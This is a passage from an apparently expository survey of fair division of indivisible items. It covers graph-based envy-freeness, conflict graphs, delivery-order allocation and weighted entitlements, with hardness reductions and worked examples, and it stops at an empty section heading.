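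Requiring the highest total value instead of PO makes the problem NP-hard on these networks, even if all values are 0, 1 or 2. With ordinary envy-freeness, by contrast, maximum total value is an easier requirement than PO. The proof of hardness uses the NP-complete problem CLIQUE, which asks whether a graph has k vertices that are all joined to each other. Each vertex and each edge becomes an agent, and each vertex agent sees the agents for its edges. A supervisor sees everyone. There are k vertex goods, k(k − 1)/2 edge goods and one extra good.

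| | Each vertex good | Each edge good | Extra good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vertex agents | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Edge agents | 0 | 2 | 0 |

To reach the highest total, vertex goods must go to vertex agents, edge goods to edge agents and the extra good to the supervisor. The supervisor's value is then 1, so nobody else can have two goods. A vertex agent with nothing would envy an edge agent with a good. Every edge that receives a good must therefore join two of the k vertices that receive one, which is possible only if those k vertices are all joined to each other.

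Networks can also make an easy problem hard. Suppose all agents want the same items and value each at 1. An ordinary EF allocation exists exactly when the number of wanted items is a multiple of the number of agents, and any allocation of all the items is PO. On an arbitrary network, the same problem is NP-hard. Bredereck and colleagues again prove this by a reduction from CLIQUE, with a group of agents for each vertex and a single agent for each edge. Agents who watch each other in a cycle must all have the same number of wanted items, so a group of x such agents needs either none or at least x. A much larger group watching all the vertex groups forces everyone else to have at most one item. An edge agent can have an item only if both groups that watch her have theirs.

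The table shows how hard it is to find a graph-envy-free and PO allocation or determine that none exists. In a strongly connected network, a chain of arrows leads from every agent to every other. Ordinary envy-freeness belongs in the column for strongly connected networks.

| Valuations | No cycles | Strongly connected | Any network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, values 0 and 1 | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-hard |
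| Identical, any values | Polynomial time | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Different, values 0 and 1 | Polynomial time | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Different, any values | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᴾ-hard | Σ₂ᴾ-hard |

A stricter criterion can be easier to handle. It requires each agent to value her own bundle strictly above the bundles of those she watches. If all agents again want the same items, this is impossible when the network has a cycle. Otherwise, each agent needs as many wanted items as there are arrows in the longest chain that starts at her, and any surplus can go to someone nobody watches. Checking whether such an allocation exists takes linear time. With identical valuations and arbitrary values, however, the strict version is NP-hard even on networks without cycles, where the ordinary version is easy.

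### Neighbors with adjacent bundles

In *Keeping the Harmony Between Neighbors* (2024), Hummel and Igarashi combine local comparisons with connected bundles. The network of agents depends on the allocation, because two agents are neighbors if an item in one's bundle is adjacent to an item in the other's, as with countries that share a border.

The criterion applies the pairwise maximin share (PMMS), a two-agent MMS test, only to neighbors and considers only connected splits of their combined items. An agent with no items compares herself with everyone, since otherwise giving one agent everything would satisfy the criterion.

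The connected allocation with the largest product of values is always PO and gives each agent at least half her PMMS. To see why, let i and j be neighbors with positive values, and let M be their combined items. Agent i could split M into two connected bundles worth at least her PMMS each, and agent j could then choose one worth at least vⱼ(M)/2 to her. The product of their values would be at least PMMSᵢ × vⱼ(M)/2. Their product in the product-maximizing allocation is at least as large, and agent j's value there is at most vⱼ(M), so agent i has at least half her PMMS.

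This method can't guarantee more. Suppose two agents divide four items on a path. Agent 1 values each item at 1, and agent 2 values only the middle two, at 1 each. Giving agent 1 the first item and agent 2 the rest yields the largest possible product of values, 2. Agent 1 then gets a value of 1, but her PMMS is 2.

No such guarantee is possible for EF1, since on a star one agent may get a single leaf and the other all the rest. The PMMS, however, takes the graph into account. If each leaf is worth 1 and the center is worth 0, any connected split gives one side at most one leaf, so each agent's PMMS is at most 1.

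Meeting everyone's PMMS doesn't ensure that each agent gets a good share of the whole. Suppose three agents all value four items on a path at 1, 10, 10 and 10. Giving the first item to agent 1, the second to agent 2 and the last two to agent 3 meets everyone's PMMS. Agent 1 compares herself only with agent 2, and any split of their two items leaves one side with at most 1. But her MMS is 10, because the path can be split into the first two items together and the other two separately. Without a graph, an allocation that meets the PMMS for every pair gives everyone at least 10/17 of her MMS. *Tight Maximin Share Guarantees of EFX and PMMS* (2026) shows that neither PMMS nor EFX guarantees a larger fraction.

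Hummel and Igarashi also proved that three agents on a path can always get their full PMMS, with an allocation that a polynomial-time algorithm can find. If all agents have the same valuation, a connected allocation that satisfies both PMMS and MMS exists on every connected graph, and finding one on a tree takes polynomial time. For arbitrary valuations and graphs, they left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any constant fraction of the PMMS.

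### Items that clash

An employee can't work two shifts at once, and a student can't take two courses that meet at the same time. A conflict graph represents such cases by joining any two items that can't go to the same agent. Some items may have to stay unallocated, so an allocation need not include them all. All items can be allocated if each one clashes with fewer others than there are agents, because when we hand out the items one at a time, some agent always holds nothing that clashes with the next one. *Leveraging Matchings in Constrained Fair Division with a Conflict Graph* (2026) uses this condition.

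Even when it is possible to allocate every good, doing so may violate EF1. Suppose two agents both value four goods a, b, c and d at 1, 3, 1 and 3, and each good clashes with the next. The only way to allocate all four gives {a, c} to one agent and {b, d} to the other. The first agent's bundle is worth 2, so she still envies the second agent after either b or d is removed, since the remaining good is worth 3.

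EF1 and PO also conflict. *Fair Allocation under Conflict Constraints* (Equbal, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) shows this for two agents and five chores on a path, which cost each agent 2, 10, 1, 10 and 2. Leaving every chore undone would be best for both agents, so we compare only maximal allocations, in which no leftover item could go to any agent without a clash. If a maximal allocation gives an agent a chore costing 10, both agents would be better off if that agent had the two end chores and the other had the middle one. The only other maximal allocations already split the chores this way, with costs of 4 and 1. The agent with a cost of 4 still has a cost of 2 after dropping a chore, which is more than the other agent's 1, so no allocation is both EF1 and PO. Six goods in a ring, worth 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 2 to both agents, cause the same conflict, because every PO allocation gives one agent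 all the goods worth 2 and the other all those worth 1.

Researchers therefore ask for EF1 and maximality, where maximality is weaker than PO for goods. Igarashi, Manurangsi and Yoneda (2025), in *Dividing Conflicting Items Fairly*, proved that an allocation satisfying both always exists for two agents with monotone valuations, whatever the conflict graph. Cut-and-choose reduces the problem to the case of identical valuations.

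Let S be a set of non-clashing goods with the highest possible value. Agent 1 starts with S, and the goods in S move to agent 2 one at a time. Agent 1 can add a good from outside S once everything in S that clashes with it has moved. Agent 2 can hold a good from outside S only until the first good in S that clashes with it moves. Igarashi and colleagues choose the goods from outside S so that every allocation along the way is maximal.

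Agent 1 starts at least as well off as agent 2, and agent 2 ends at least as well off as agent 1, so at some step agent 2 catches up with or overtakes agent 1. Let g be the good that moves in this step, and suppose the allocation before it was not EF1. Then agent 1's other goods were worth more than agent 2's whole bundle. Agent 1 keeps those goods and agent 2 gains only g, so after the step agent 1 doesn't envy agent 2 once g is removed. Agent 2 doesn't envy agent 1 either, because agent 2 is now at least as well off. So the allocation either before or after this step is EF1.

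In the example with goods worth 1, 3, 1 and 3, S is {b, d}, and agent 2 starts with {a, c}. After b moves, agent 1 has {a, d}, agent 2 has {b}, and c stays unallocated because it clashes with both b and d. The bundles are worth 4 and 3, so the allocation is EF1.

Finding the most valuable set S can be hard, but the method can start from any maximal set of goods that don't clash. If it fails, it finds a more valuable set to start from. It takes polynomial time for additive valuations and pseudo-polynomial time for other monotone valuations. The result also holds for chores, but not for mixtures of goods and chores. If both agents value one item at 1 and another at −1, and the two items clash, each agent must get one of them, which violates EF1.

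With more agents, the guarantee fails. Equbal and colleagues give an example with four agents who share the same additive valuation. Three goods are worth 2 each, three are worth 3 each, and every good of one kind clashes with every good of the other. Each good clashes with only three others, so one of the four agents can always take it, and a maximal allocation must include all six goods. If three agents hold one good worth 3 each, the fourth holds the other three goods, which are worth 6, or 4 after one is removed, so the first three still envy the fourth. Otherwise, someone has at least two goods worth 3, and at least two agents have none. Two of those agents share at most three goods worth 2, so one of them has at most one good and still envies the bundle with two goods worth 3 after one good is removed.

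Igarashi and colleagues found a counterexample with three agents, seven goods, and identical valuations that are monotone but not additive. Whether three agents with additive valuations always have a maximal EF1 allocation is still open. Equbal and colleagues showed how to turn any counterexample with identical valuations into a proof that deciding whether such an allocation exists is NP-hard. The problem is therefore NP-hard for three agents with monotone valuations and for any fixed number of four or more agents with additive valuations.

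The guarantee holds again for any number of agents with the same additive valuation when the conflict graph is a path. Giving each agent one good from each block of n ensures EF1, as in the model of an allocator with her own preferences. For three or more agents, a theorem on graph coloring implies that this can be done without giving anyone two goods that clash.

A maximal EFX allocation may not exist even for two agents when the conflict graph is a path. Suppose both agents value four goods at 1, 1, 1 and 4, in path order. Under EFX, the agent with the last good can hold nothing else. The other agent can hold at most two of the first three goods, so the first or second good is left over. Neither clashes with the last good, so the agent holding the last good could take the leftover one, and the allocation isn't maximal.

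### Deliveries

*Fair Distribution of Delivery Orders* (Hosseini, Narang and Wąs, 2023) considers agents who deliver packages from a central hub. The hub and the orders are the vertices of a tree, and the edges are roads of equal length. An agent's cost is the number of different roads she uses, which is half the length of her round trip. Orders are therefore chores, but their costs aren't additive because one trip can serve several orders. Everyone has the same costs, so EF is equivalent to EQ, EF1 is equivalent to EQ1, and an agent's MMS is the smallest possible cost for the busiest agent.

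Besides PO, Hosseini and colleagues consider allocations with the least total cost, in which no two agents use the same road. Suppose two agents serve four orders. Order a is on one side of the hub, and b, c and d are in a line on the other side, with b closest to the hub.

| Allocation | Costs | EF1 | MMS | PO | Least total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} and {b, c, d} | 1 and 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
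| {a, c} and {b, d} | 3 and 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Nothing and {a, b, c, d} | 0 and 4 | No | No | Yes | Yes |

No allocation here is both EF1 and PO. Whoever delivers d passes b and c on the way, so PO requires her to serve all three. Her cost is then at least 3, and still at least 2 after dropping any one order, while the other agent's cost is at most 1.

MMS and PO are always compatible because all agents have the same costs, so the leximin allocation satisfies both. But MMS can conflict with minimizing total cost. For example, if one road leads from the hub to x, separate roads lead from x to y and z, and each road costs 1, two agents can split the tasks at a cost of 2 each. The total cost is lowest when one agent does everything, at a cost of 3.

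| Criteria | Does an allocation always exist? | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| EF1 | Yes | Polynomial time |
| MMS | Yes | NP-hard to find |
| MMS and PO | Yes | NP-hard to find |
| EF1 and PO | No | NP-hard to decide |
| EF1 and least total cost | No | NP-hard to decide |
| MMS and least total cost | No | NP-hard to decide |

A reduction from 3-PARTITION shows that computing an MMS allocation is hard. Each integer s becomes a line of s orders leading away from the hub, and there is one agent for each group that the integers must form. Whoever delivers the last order in a line has to travel the whole line. The agents can therefore have equal costs without sharing any road only if the integers can be divided into groups with equal sums.

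On these trees, every allocation that is EF1 and PO is also MMS, although EF1 alone doesn't imply MMS. Hosseini and colleagues first show that the agents' costs in such an allocation differ by at most 1. Suppose an EF1 allocation has a larger gap. Then a busiest agent i must save at least 2 by dropping some order w, so another agent j serves the order just before w on the road from the hub. If j's cost is lower, i can keep w and take all of j's orders, which adds only one road to j's old route, while j takes i's other orders. Neither is worse off and at least one is better off, so the allocation wasn't PO. If j is equally busy, the same argument continues from j until it reaches a less busy agent or forms a cycle. If it forms a cycle, exchanges around the cycle give an improvement.

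Suppose an EF1 and PO allocation were not MMS. Then another allocation would have a smaller maximum cost. Since all the original costs are within 1 of the original maximum, the new allocation would leave nobody worse off and would make the agent who had the maximum cost better off, which contradicts PO.

PO is also hard to check. Hosseini and Schierreich (2025), in *The Algorithmic Landscape of Fair and Efficient Distribution of Delivery Orders*, propose a weaker condition called non-wastefulness. An agent may serve an order only if she also serves a dead end at or beyond it, so she would pass the order anyway. Checking this condition takes polynomial time, and a linear-time algorithm can make any allocation non-wasteful without raising anyone's cost. Non-wastefulness is therefore always compatible with MMS, but not always with EF1, as the example with four orders shows.

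All the problems in the table are solvable in polynomial time when the number of agents is fixed, but if roads differ in length, finding an MMS allocation is NP-hard even for two agents.

Hosseini and colleagues also measured how much fairness raises total cost on random trees. For two agents, the lowest-cost MMS allocation had a median total cost about 19% above the minimum on trees of size 50 and 5% above it on trees of size 500. For three agents, the gap fell from 30% to 17%. EF1 and PO allocations became more common as the trees grew and less common as the number of agents rose.

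## Which hardness results carry over to agents with unequal entitlements?

Most hardness results carry over to agents with unequal entitlements without a new proof, because equal entitlements are a special case. Existence guarantees and algorithms often don't carry over. In weighted fair division, each agent i has a positive weight wᵢ and an entitlement of wᵢ/W, where W is the sum of all the weights. For example, an investor who paid 3/5 of the cost of a facility expects more of its time slots than a partner who paid 1/5.

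### The weighted criteria

Chakraborty, Igarashi and colleagues (2019), in *Weighted Envy-Freeness in Indivisible Item Allocation*, compare bundles by value per unit of weight. If agent 2 has twice agent 1's weight, agent 1 envies agent 2 only if agent 1 values agent 2's bundle at more than twice her own. The table gives this criterion and related ones for goods, and each line holds for all agents i and j.

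| Criterion | Condition |
|---|---|
| WEF | vᵢ(Aᵢ)/wᵢ ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ)/wⱼ |
| WEF1 / WEFX | vᵢ(Aᵢ)/wᵢ ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ − g)/wⱼ for some / every g in Aⱼ |
| WPROP | vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ (wᵢ/W) · vᵢ(M) |
| WPROP1 | WPROP, or vᵢ(Aᵢ + g) ≥ (wᵢ/W) · vᵢ(M) for some g outside Aᵢ |
| WMMS | vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ WMMSᵢ, the maximum over all splits (S₁, …, Sₙ) of minⱼ (wᵢ/wⱼ) · vᵢ(Sⱼ) |

Alireza Farhadi and co-authors introduced the weighted maximin share (WMMS). To calculate hers, an agent imagines dividing the items into one bundle for each agent so that the lowest ratio of a bundle's value to her to its recipient's weight is as high as possible, then multiplies that ratio by her own weight. Pareto optimality (PO) does not depend on weights.

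In the four-good instance used to introduce the criteria, agent 1 values a, b, c and d at 6, 2, 1 and 1, and agent 2 values them at 4, 3, 2 and 1. Suppose agent 1 has weight 2 and agent 2 has weight 1. The matched allocation, which gives a to agent 1 and the rest to agent 2, met every criterion with equal weights. It is no longer WEF, because agent 1 has 6/2 = 3 per unit of weight and values agent 2's bundle at 4. It is still WEF1, because removing b lowers that 4 to 2. Moving d to agent 1 makes the allocation WEF. Agent 1 then has 3.5 per unit of weight and values agent 2's bundle at 3, while agent 2 has 5 and values agent 1's bundle at 2.5 per unit of weight. Both agents also get at least their WMMS, which is 6 for agent 1 and 3 for agent 2.

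### Equal weights as a special case

When all weights are equal, every condition in the table reduces to its plain version. An algorithm that decides whether a WEF allocation exists for any given weights therefore also decides whether an EF allocation exists. More generally, a weighted problem is at least as hard as its plain version if the weights are part of the input and the weighted criterion reduces to the plain one when they are equal. Impossibility results carry over too, because a counterexample with equal weights is also a weighted counterexample.

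| Does an allocation exist that is … | Hardness that carries over from equal weights |
|---|---|
| WEF, or WPROP | NP-hard for two agents, strongly NP-hard for any number |
| WEF and PO | Σ₂ᴾ-hard |
| WEFX and PO | Σ₂ᴾ-hard |
| WMMS | Δ₂ᴾ-hard, even for five agents |
| WEF1, with maximum total value | NP-hard |
| WPROP, with connected bundles on a path | NP-hard |
| WEF1 and PO, with connected bundles on a path | NP-hard |
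| A WEFX orientation | NP-hard, even if all values are 0 or 1 |
| WEF1, or WPROP1 | None, because EF1 and PROP1 allocations always exist |

Hardness results still carry over under graph constraints, since those constraints don't involve the weights. They also carry over for equitability if we extend it to compare vᵢ(Aᵢ)/wᵢ across agents. Under that extension, deciding whether an allocation is both EQ1 and PO remains hard when goods may have zero value.

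Many of these problems get no harder with weights either. Checking WEF takes only two extra divisions per comparison, so deciding whether a WEF allocation exists stays in NP, and deciding whether one that is both WEF and PO exists stays in Σ₂ᴾ. For two agents, an allocation that is WEF and PO exists whenever a WEF one does, for the same reason as with equal weights.

The AnyPrice share doesn't meet the conditions for this transfer. Its definition gives each agent a budget equal to her entitlement, which is 1/n when entitlements are equal. Even then, the share can be larger than the maximin share, so the hardness of computing maximin shares doesn't automatically apply. But there is an easy direct reduction from PARTITION, which uses an equivalent definition of the share. The agent picks a collection of bundles, which may overlap, and gives them fractions that add up to 1. For each good, the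 fractions of the bundles that contain it may add up to at most her entitlement. Her share is the highest value she can achieve for the least valuable bundle in the collection.

Suppose the agent is entitled to half, and the goods have values that sum to 2T. If these values split into two equal halves, she can give each half a fraction of ½, so her AnyPrice share is at least T. Conversely, the average value of the bundles in any collection, weighted by their fractions, is at most T. So if the least valuable bundle is worth T, every bundle is worth exactly T, and any of them solves PARTITION. Computing the AnyPrice share is therefore NP-hard.

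*Average Envy-freeness for Indivisible Items* (Han, Tao and Xia, 2023) studies cases where entitlements are not part of the input because agents' contributions depend on the allocation. An agent compares the average value of the items in her bundle with the average value, to her, of the items in another's. Since the allocation determines these comparisons, equal weights are not a special case, and the problem needs its own hardness proof. The paper proves that deciding whether an average envy-free allocation exists is NP-complete. An allocation that is average envy-free up to one item always exists and can be found in polynomial time, but finding one is NP-hard if the size of each bundle is also prescribed.

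### Two agents entitled to 2/3 and 1/3

The special-case argument fails when the weights are fixed and unequal. An algorithm that works only for entitlements of 2/3 and 1/3 can't handle an instance with equal entitlements, so it could in principle be fast even though equal division is hard. We need a new reduction to rule this out.

Adding a single good worth T to a PARTITION instance does not prove that deciding whether a WEF allocation exists is hard when entitlements are unequal. Suppose the PARTITION numbers sum to 2T, and two agents with identical values divide goods worth these numbers plus the extra good. The total is 3T, with agent 1 entitled to 2T and agent 2 to T. If agent 1 gets the extra good, the other goods must be split equally by value. But agent 2 can instead take the extra good and leave the rest to agent 1, so a WEF allocation exists whether or not the numbers can be split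 equally.

Two larger goods, worth 7T and 3T, solve this problem and bring the total to 12T. Since the agents have identical values, WEF requires v(A₁)/2 = v(A₂), so agent 1 must get exactly 8T and agent 2 exactly 4T.

- Agent 2 can't have the 7T good, because it is worth more than 4T.
- Agent 2 needs the 3T good, because all the numbers together are worth only 2T.
- She therefore needs numbers that sum to exactly T, and the other numbers bring agent 1 to 8T.

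A WEF allocation thus exists exactly when the numbers can be split into two sets with equal sums. For example, if the numbers are 3, 2 and 1, then T = 3 and the extra goods are worth 21 and 9. Agent 2 is entitled to 12, which she can get from the goods worth 9 and 3.

The same idea works for any fixed whole-number weights p > q. We add goods worth pC − T and qC − T, with C larger than both 2T/q and T/(p − q), so the total is (p + q)C. Agent 2, who has weight q, must then get the smaller extra good and numbers that sum to T. Weights 2 and 1 with C = 4T give the extra goods above.

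This reduction also covers two of the graph models. If a multigraph has two agents and every good is an edge between them, every allocation is an orientation, so deciding whether a WEF orientation exists is NP-hard for these weights. For connected bundles, we make both extra goods adjacent to every good that represents a number. Each agent holds one of the extra goods, so her bundle is connected.

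Unequal weights also seem to make exactly fair allocations rarer. Chakraborty and colleagues generated random instances with two to five agents and two to nine goods, and compared equal weights with weights of 1, 2, 3 and so on. WEF allocations were almost always rarer than EF ones.

### Where a WEF1 allocation always exists

Deciding whether an allocation with a given property exists can't be hard if one always exists. Chakraborty and colleagues proved that WEF1 allocations always exist for goods with additive valuations. Their algorithm is a weighted picking sequence in which the agent with the smallest tᵢ/wᵢ picks next and takes her favorite remaining good, where tᵢ is the number of goods she has picked so far and wᵢ is her weight. Three agents with weights 1, 2 and 4 pick in the order 1, 2, 3, 3, 2, 3, 3, and then repeat it.

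This is WEF1 because we can match each of agent j's picks after her first with wᵢ/wⱼ units of agent i's earlier picks, where each of i's picks is one unit and can be split. Agent i values each of her picks at least as much as any good that j picks afterward. When j is about to make pick r + 1, the rule ensures that r/wⱼ ≤ tᵢ/wᵢ, where tᵢ is the number of picks i has made so far. So i has made at least r·wᵢ/wⱼ picks, which is enough to match j's r picks after her first, including the one she is about to make. Therefore vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ (wᵢ/wⱼ)·vᵢ(Aⱼ − g), where g is j's first pick.

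Envy-cycle elimination, the standard method for EF1, doesn't extend to agents with unequal weights. Suppose two agents with weights 3 and 1 divide three identical goods, and agent 1 gets two of them. She has 2/3 of a good per unit of weight, while agent 2 has 1, so agent 1 envies agent 2. But swapping bundles would leave agent 1 with one good instead of two. The method still works if all agents have the same valuation.

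The guarantee for WEF1 also depends on additivity, whereas EF1 allocations exist for all monotone valuations. *Weighted Fair Division of Indivisible Items*, a 2025 review by Suksompong, gives an example with no WEF1 allocation. There are six goods, and agents 1 and 2 have weights 1 and 2. Agent 1 values each good at 1, and agent 2 values every nonempty bundle at 1. If agent 1 gets two or more goods, agent 2 has at most ½ per unit of weight but values agent 1's bundle at 1 per unit of weight, even after any one good is removed. If agent 1 gets at most one good, agent 2 gets at least five. After any one of those is removed, agent 1 values the rest at 2 or more per unit of weight, against at most 1 for her own bundle.

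### Existence guarantees that disappear

Two agents always have an EFX allocation, but a WEFX allocation may not exist. Suksompong gives this example:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, weight 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Agent 2, weight 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Agent 2 values only c and d. If she has neither, she envies agent 1 even after c or d is removed from agent 1's bundle. If she has one of them, agent 1 has the other and can have nothing else, because if an extra good were removed, she would still value agent 1's bundle at 1/3 and her own at only 1/4. Agent 2 must then also have a and b, so agent 1 has 3/3 = 1 and values agent 2's bundle at 5/4 after a is removed, which violates WEFX. If agent 2 has both c and d, agent 1 has at most 2/3 and values agent 2's bundle at 3/4 or more after any one good is removed. All these comparisons are strict, so the example still works if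 we replace the zero values with tiny positive ones.

*Almost Envy-Free Allocations of Indivisible Goods or Chores with Entitlements* (Hajiaghayi, Springer and Yami, 2023) proves that for two agents, one can't guarantee more than a 0.786 fraction of WEFX. It also gives counterexamples for three agents and for chores. But if two agents have weights 1 and W, where W is a whole number, a WEFX allocation of goods always exists. Agent 2, who has weight W, makes W + 1 bundles by repeatedly adding her most valuable remaining good to the bundle she values least. Agent 1 takes her favorite bundle, and agent 2 gets the rest.

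Agent 1's bundle is worth at least the average to her, so she doesn't envy agent 2. Agent 2 values each of her W bundles at least as much as agent 1's bundle after any one good is removed from it, so the allocation is also WEFX for her. A WEFX allocation therefore always exists for two agents with weights 1 and 2, but not always for two agents with weights 3 and 4.

Maximin shares behave similarly. Two agents can always get their plain maximin shares, but not their weighted ones. Suppose agent 1 has weight 10 and agent 2 has weight 1:

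| | x | y | z | WMMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

Agent 1's weighted maximin share (WMMS) comes from keeping x and y and leaving z, so both bundles are worth 1 per unit of weight. Agent 2's share comes from keeping x. Agent 1 reaches its share of 10 only with both x and y, but agent 2 needs one of them, so no allocation gives both agents their full shares. Farhadi and co-authors proved that n agents can always each get 1/n of their WMMS, and that no larger fraction can be guaranteed in general. With equal weights, each agent can always get 7/9 of its share.

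In both cases, a suitable allocation for two agents may not exist when their weights are unequal. A proof that deciding existence is hard can't rely on equal weights, because a suitable allocation always exists in that case.

Other ways of extending the maximin share to unequal entitlements keep a constant guarantee. Moshe Babaioff, Tomer Ezra and Uriel Feige proved that, whatever the entitlements, there is always an allocation that gives every agent at least 3/5 of her AnyPrice share. Teh (2026), in *Weighted Fair Division of Indivisible Mixed Manna*, proved that an exact WMMS allocation always exists for mixtures of goods and chores if each agent i values every item at aᵢ, 0 or −aᵢ, where aᵢ can differ between agents. A polynomial-time algorithm finds one that is also fPO. If an agent may also value some items at a second positive amount, such an allocation may not exist, even with two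 agents and three items.

### What WEF1 no longer implies

With equal weights, EF1 implies PROP1, but with unequal weights, WEF1 doesn't imply WPROP1. Suksompong illustrates this with ten identical goods and ten agents, nine with weight 1 and one with weight 100. Under WEF1, every agent must get exactly one good, because an agent with nothing would still envy anyone with two after one was removed. But the agent with weight 100 is entitled to about 9.2 goods, so WPROP1 requires giving her at least nine. No allocation here meets both criteria, although each can always be met alone. Chakraborty and colleagues showed that WEF1 does imply proportionality up to n − 1 goods, and that this can't be improved to n − 2 when there are three or more agents.

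With equal weights, EF1 guarantees each agent 1/n of her maximin share. But Chakraborty and colleagues proved that WEF1 guarantees no positive fraction of the WMMS, even together with PO. Suppose agent 1 has weight 100 and values two goods at 100 and 1, while agent 2 has weight 1 and values them at 1 and 0. Giving the first good to agent 2 and the second to agent 1 is WEF1 because each bundle has one good, and PO because agent 1 could gain only by taking the one good agent 2 values. Agent 1 gets 1, but her WMMS is 100. Giving both goods to agent 1 instead is also WEF1 and PO, and it gives both agents their WMMS.

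Teh showed that, with chores, WEF1 can conflict with any fixed multiple of the WMMS. Suppose agents with weights 100 and 1 divide two identical chores that each cost 1. An agent who did both would still envy the other after dropping one, so WEF1 requires one chore each. Agent 2's WMMS is only 0.02, because agent 1 could do both chores. Her cost of 1 is 50 times that, and the ratio grows with agent 1's weight.

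### A family of criteria between the extremes

Chakraborty, Segal-Halevi and Suksompong (2021), in *Weighted Fairness Notions for Indivisible Items Revisited*, explain why WEF1 and WPROP1 clash. When agent i envies agent j, we could remove a good g from j's bundle, which reduces the envy by vᵢ(g)/wⱼ, or add a copy of g to i's bundle, which reduces it by vᵢ(g)/wᵢ. With equal weights these are the same. If j has a much larger weight, however, removing g hardly helps. Their criterion WEF(x, y) allows a mixture of both:

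(vᵢ(Aᵢ) + y·vᵢ(g))/wᵢ ≥ (vᵢ(Aⱼ) − x·vᵢ(g))/wⱼ for some g in Aⱼ.

WEF1 is WEF(1, 0). The corresponding relaxation of proportionality is WPROP(x, y), which WEF(x, y) implies. But WPROP1 is WPROP(0, 1), so it corresponds to WEF(0, 1) rather than WEF1. When x + y = 1 and the weights are equal, WEF(x, y) reduces to EF1. With unequal weights, a larger x protects agents with small weights, and a larger y protects those with large ones.

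For every x from 0 to 1, a picking sequence finds a WEF(x, 1 − x) allocation if the next pick always goes to the agent with the smallest (tᵢ + 1 − x)/wᵢ, where tᵢ is the number of goods agent i has already picked and wᵢ is the agent's weight. The choice of x can change the allocation. Suppose three agents with weights 4, 1 and 1 divide three identical goods, so that their exact shares are 2, ½ and ½. With x = 0, the first agent gets all three goods, and with x = 1, each agent gets one.

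| x | Next pick goes to the smallest | Goods for agents 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | tᵢ/wᵢ | 1, 1, 1 |
| ½ | (tᵢ + ½)/wᵢ | 2, 1, 0 |
| 0 | (tᵢ + 1)/wᵢ | 3, 0, 0 |

Here, only the allocation for x = 1 satisfies WEF(1, 0), and only the one for x = 0 satisfies WEF(0, 1). For any two different values of x, there is an instance with identical goods in which no allocation satisfies WEF(x, 1 − x) for both, so one has to choose whom to favor. With x = ½, the rule is Webster's method for dividing parliamentary seats among parties.

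Chakraborty, Segal-Halevi and Suksompong also proposed a simpler weighted share, the plain maximin share multiplied by n times the agent's entitlement. WEF1 always ensures 1/n of this share, and no larger fraction is possible in general. But WEF(x, 1 − x) ensures no positive fraction of it when x is below 1.

### WEF1 with Pareto optimality

With equal weights, an allocation that maximizes the product of the agents' values is EF1 and PO. With unequal weights, maximizing the product of vᵢ(Aᵢ) raised to the power wᵢ can violate WEF1 when goods are indivisible, although it would give each agent exactly her entitlement if the goods were identical and divisible. In Suksompong's example, two agents with weights 1 and 4 divide seven identical goods. The product is largest when agent 1 gets one good and agent 2 gets six, which yields 1 × 6⁴ = 1,296, compared with 2 × 5⁴ = 1,250 for a split of two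 and five. Agent 1 then has a value of 1 per unit of weight, while agent 2's bundle is worth 5/4 per unit of weight even after one good is removed.

Chakraborty and colleagues showed that this allocation can violate WEF up to any fixed number of goods, even for two agents with identical valuations. However, it always satisfies a weaker criterion, which requires that envy disappear after either removing a good from the envied bundle or adding a copy of that good to the envious agent's bundle. In the example, adding a copy would raise agent 1's value to 2, which is more than the 6/4 she assigns to agent 2's bundle.

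Allocations that are both WEF1 and PO exist for any number of agents, because the price-based method carries over to unequal weights. Each agent still holds only goods that give her the most value per unit of price, but the algorithm balances the price of each bundle divided by its owner's weight. It runs in pseudo-polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for all weights would also settle the open question of whether EF1 and PO allocations can be found in polynomial time.

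For two agents, a much simpler method takes polynomial time. Assume that both agents value every good positively.

1. **Sort.** Order the goods by v₁(g)/v₂(g), from highest to lowest.
2. **Cut.** Give agent 1 goods from the start of the list until she no longer envies agent 2 up to the next good on the list. Agent 2 gets the rest.

With weights 2 and 1, the goods in the four-good instance come in the order a, d, b, c. After agent 1 gets a, her weighted value is 6/2 = 3. She also values {b, c}, agent 2's bundle without d, at 3, so the algorithm stops with the matched allocation. In general, just before agent 1 got her last good, she had too little for the algorithm to stop. Given the ordering of the ratios, this implies that agent 2 doesn't envy agent 1 once that good is removed. No exchange can help one agent without hurting the other, because agent 1 has the goods with the highest ratios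 of her value to agent 2's.

Some other algorithms need only a small change. For a constant number of agents who only rank the goods, *Fair assignment of indivisible objects under ordinal preferences* (2013) gives a polynomial-time test for whether some allocation would be proportional under at least one set of values consistent with the rankings. Replacing 1/n with each agent's entitlement adapts the test to unequal weights. Aziz, Moulin and Sandomirskiy also found a polynomial-time algorithm for WPROP1 and PO that works for goods, chores and mixtures of the two.

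### Mixtures of goods and chores

When some items are goods and others are chores, an allocation is WEF1 if any agent's envy of another disappears after removing either one good from the envied bundle or one chore from the envious agent's own. Until 2026, it was open whether such an allocation always exists, even for three agents. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Almost Envy-Freeness for Additive Mixed Manna with Entitlements*, and Teh both proved that it does and that a polynomial-time algorithm can find one.

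Both proofs first combine goods with chores into bundles that at least one agent values at zero or more. Lin and colleagues choose these bundles so that if an agent values one at zero or more, removing a single item makes the rest worth at most zero to her. They then hand out the bundles and the leftover chores with picking sequences. If removing a whole bundle would end an agent's envy, removing that single item is enough.

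Some mixtures of goods and chores have no allocation that is both WEF1 and fPO. Mackenzie and Suzuki found such an instance with three agents, four items and equal weights. Lin and colleagues proved that a compatible allocation exists for all weights if WEF1 is relaxed to allow transferring one item between the two agents being compared, which is WEF(1, 1) for goods. For chores alone, Mahara proved that WEF1 and fPO are always compatible. *Introspectively Envy-Free and Efficient Allocation of Indivisible Mixed Manna* (2025) relaxes envy-freeness differently, by letting each agent add one item to her own bundle or remove one from it before she compares it with the others, and shows that this criterion is always compatible with fPO, for both equal and unequal weights.

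### Lotteries with entitlements

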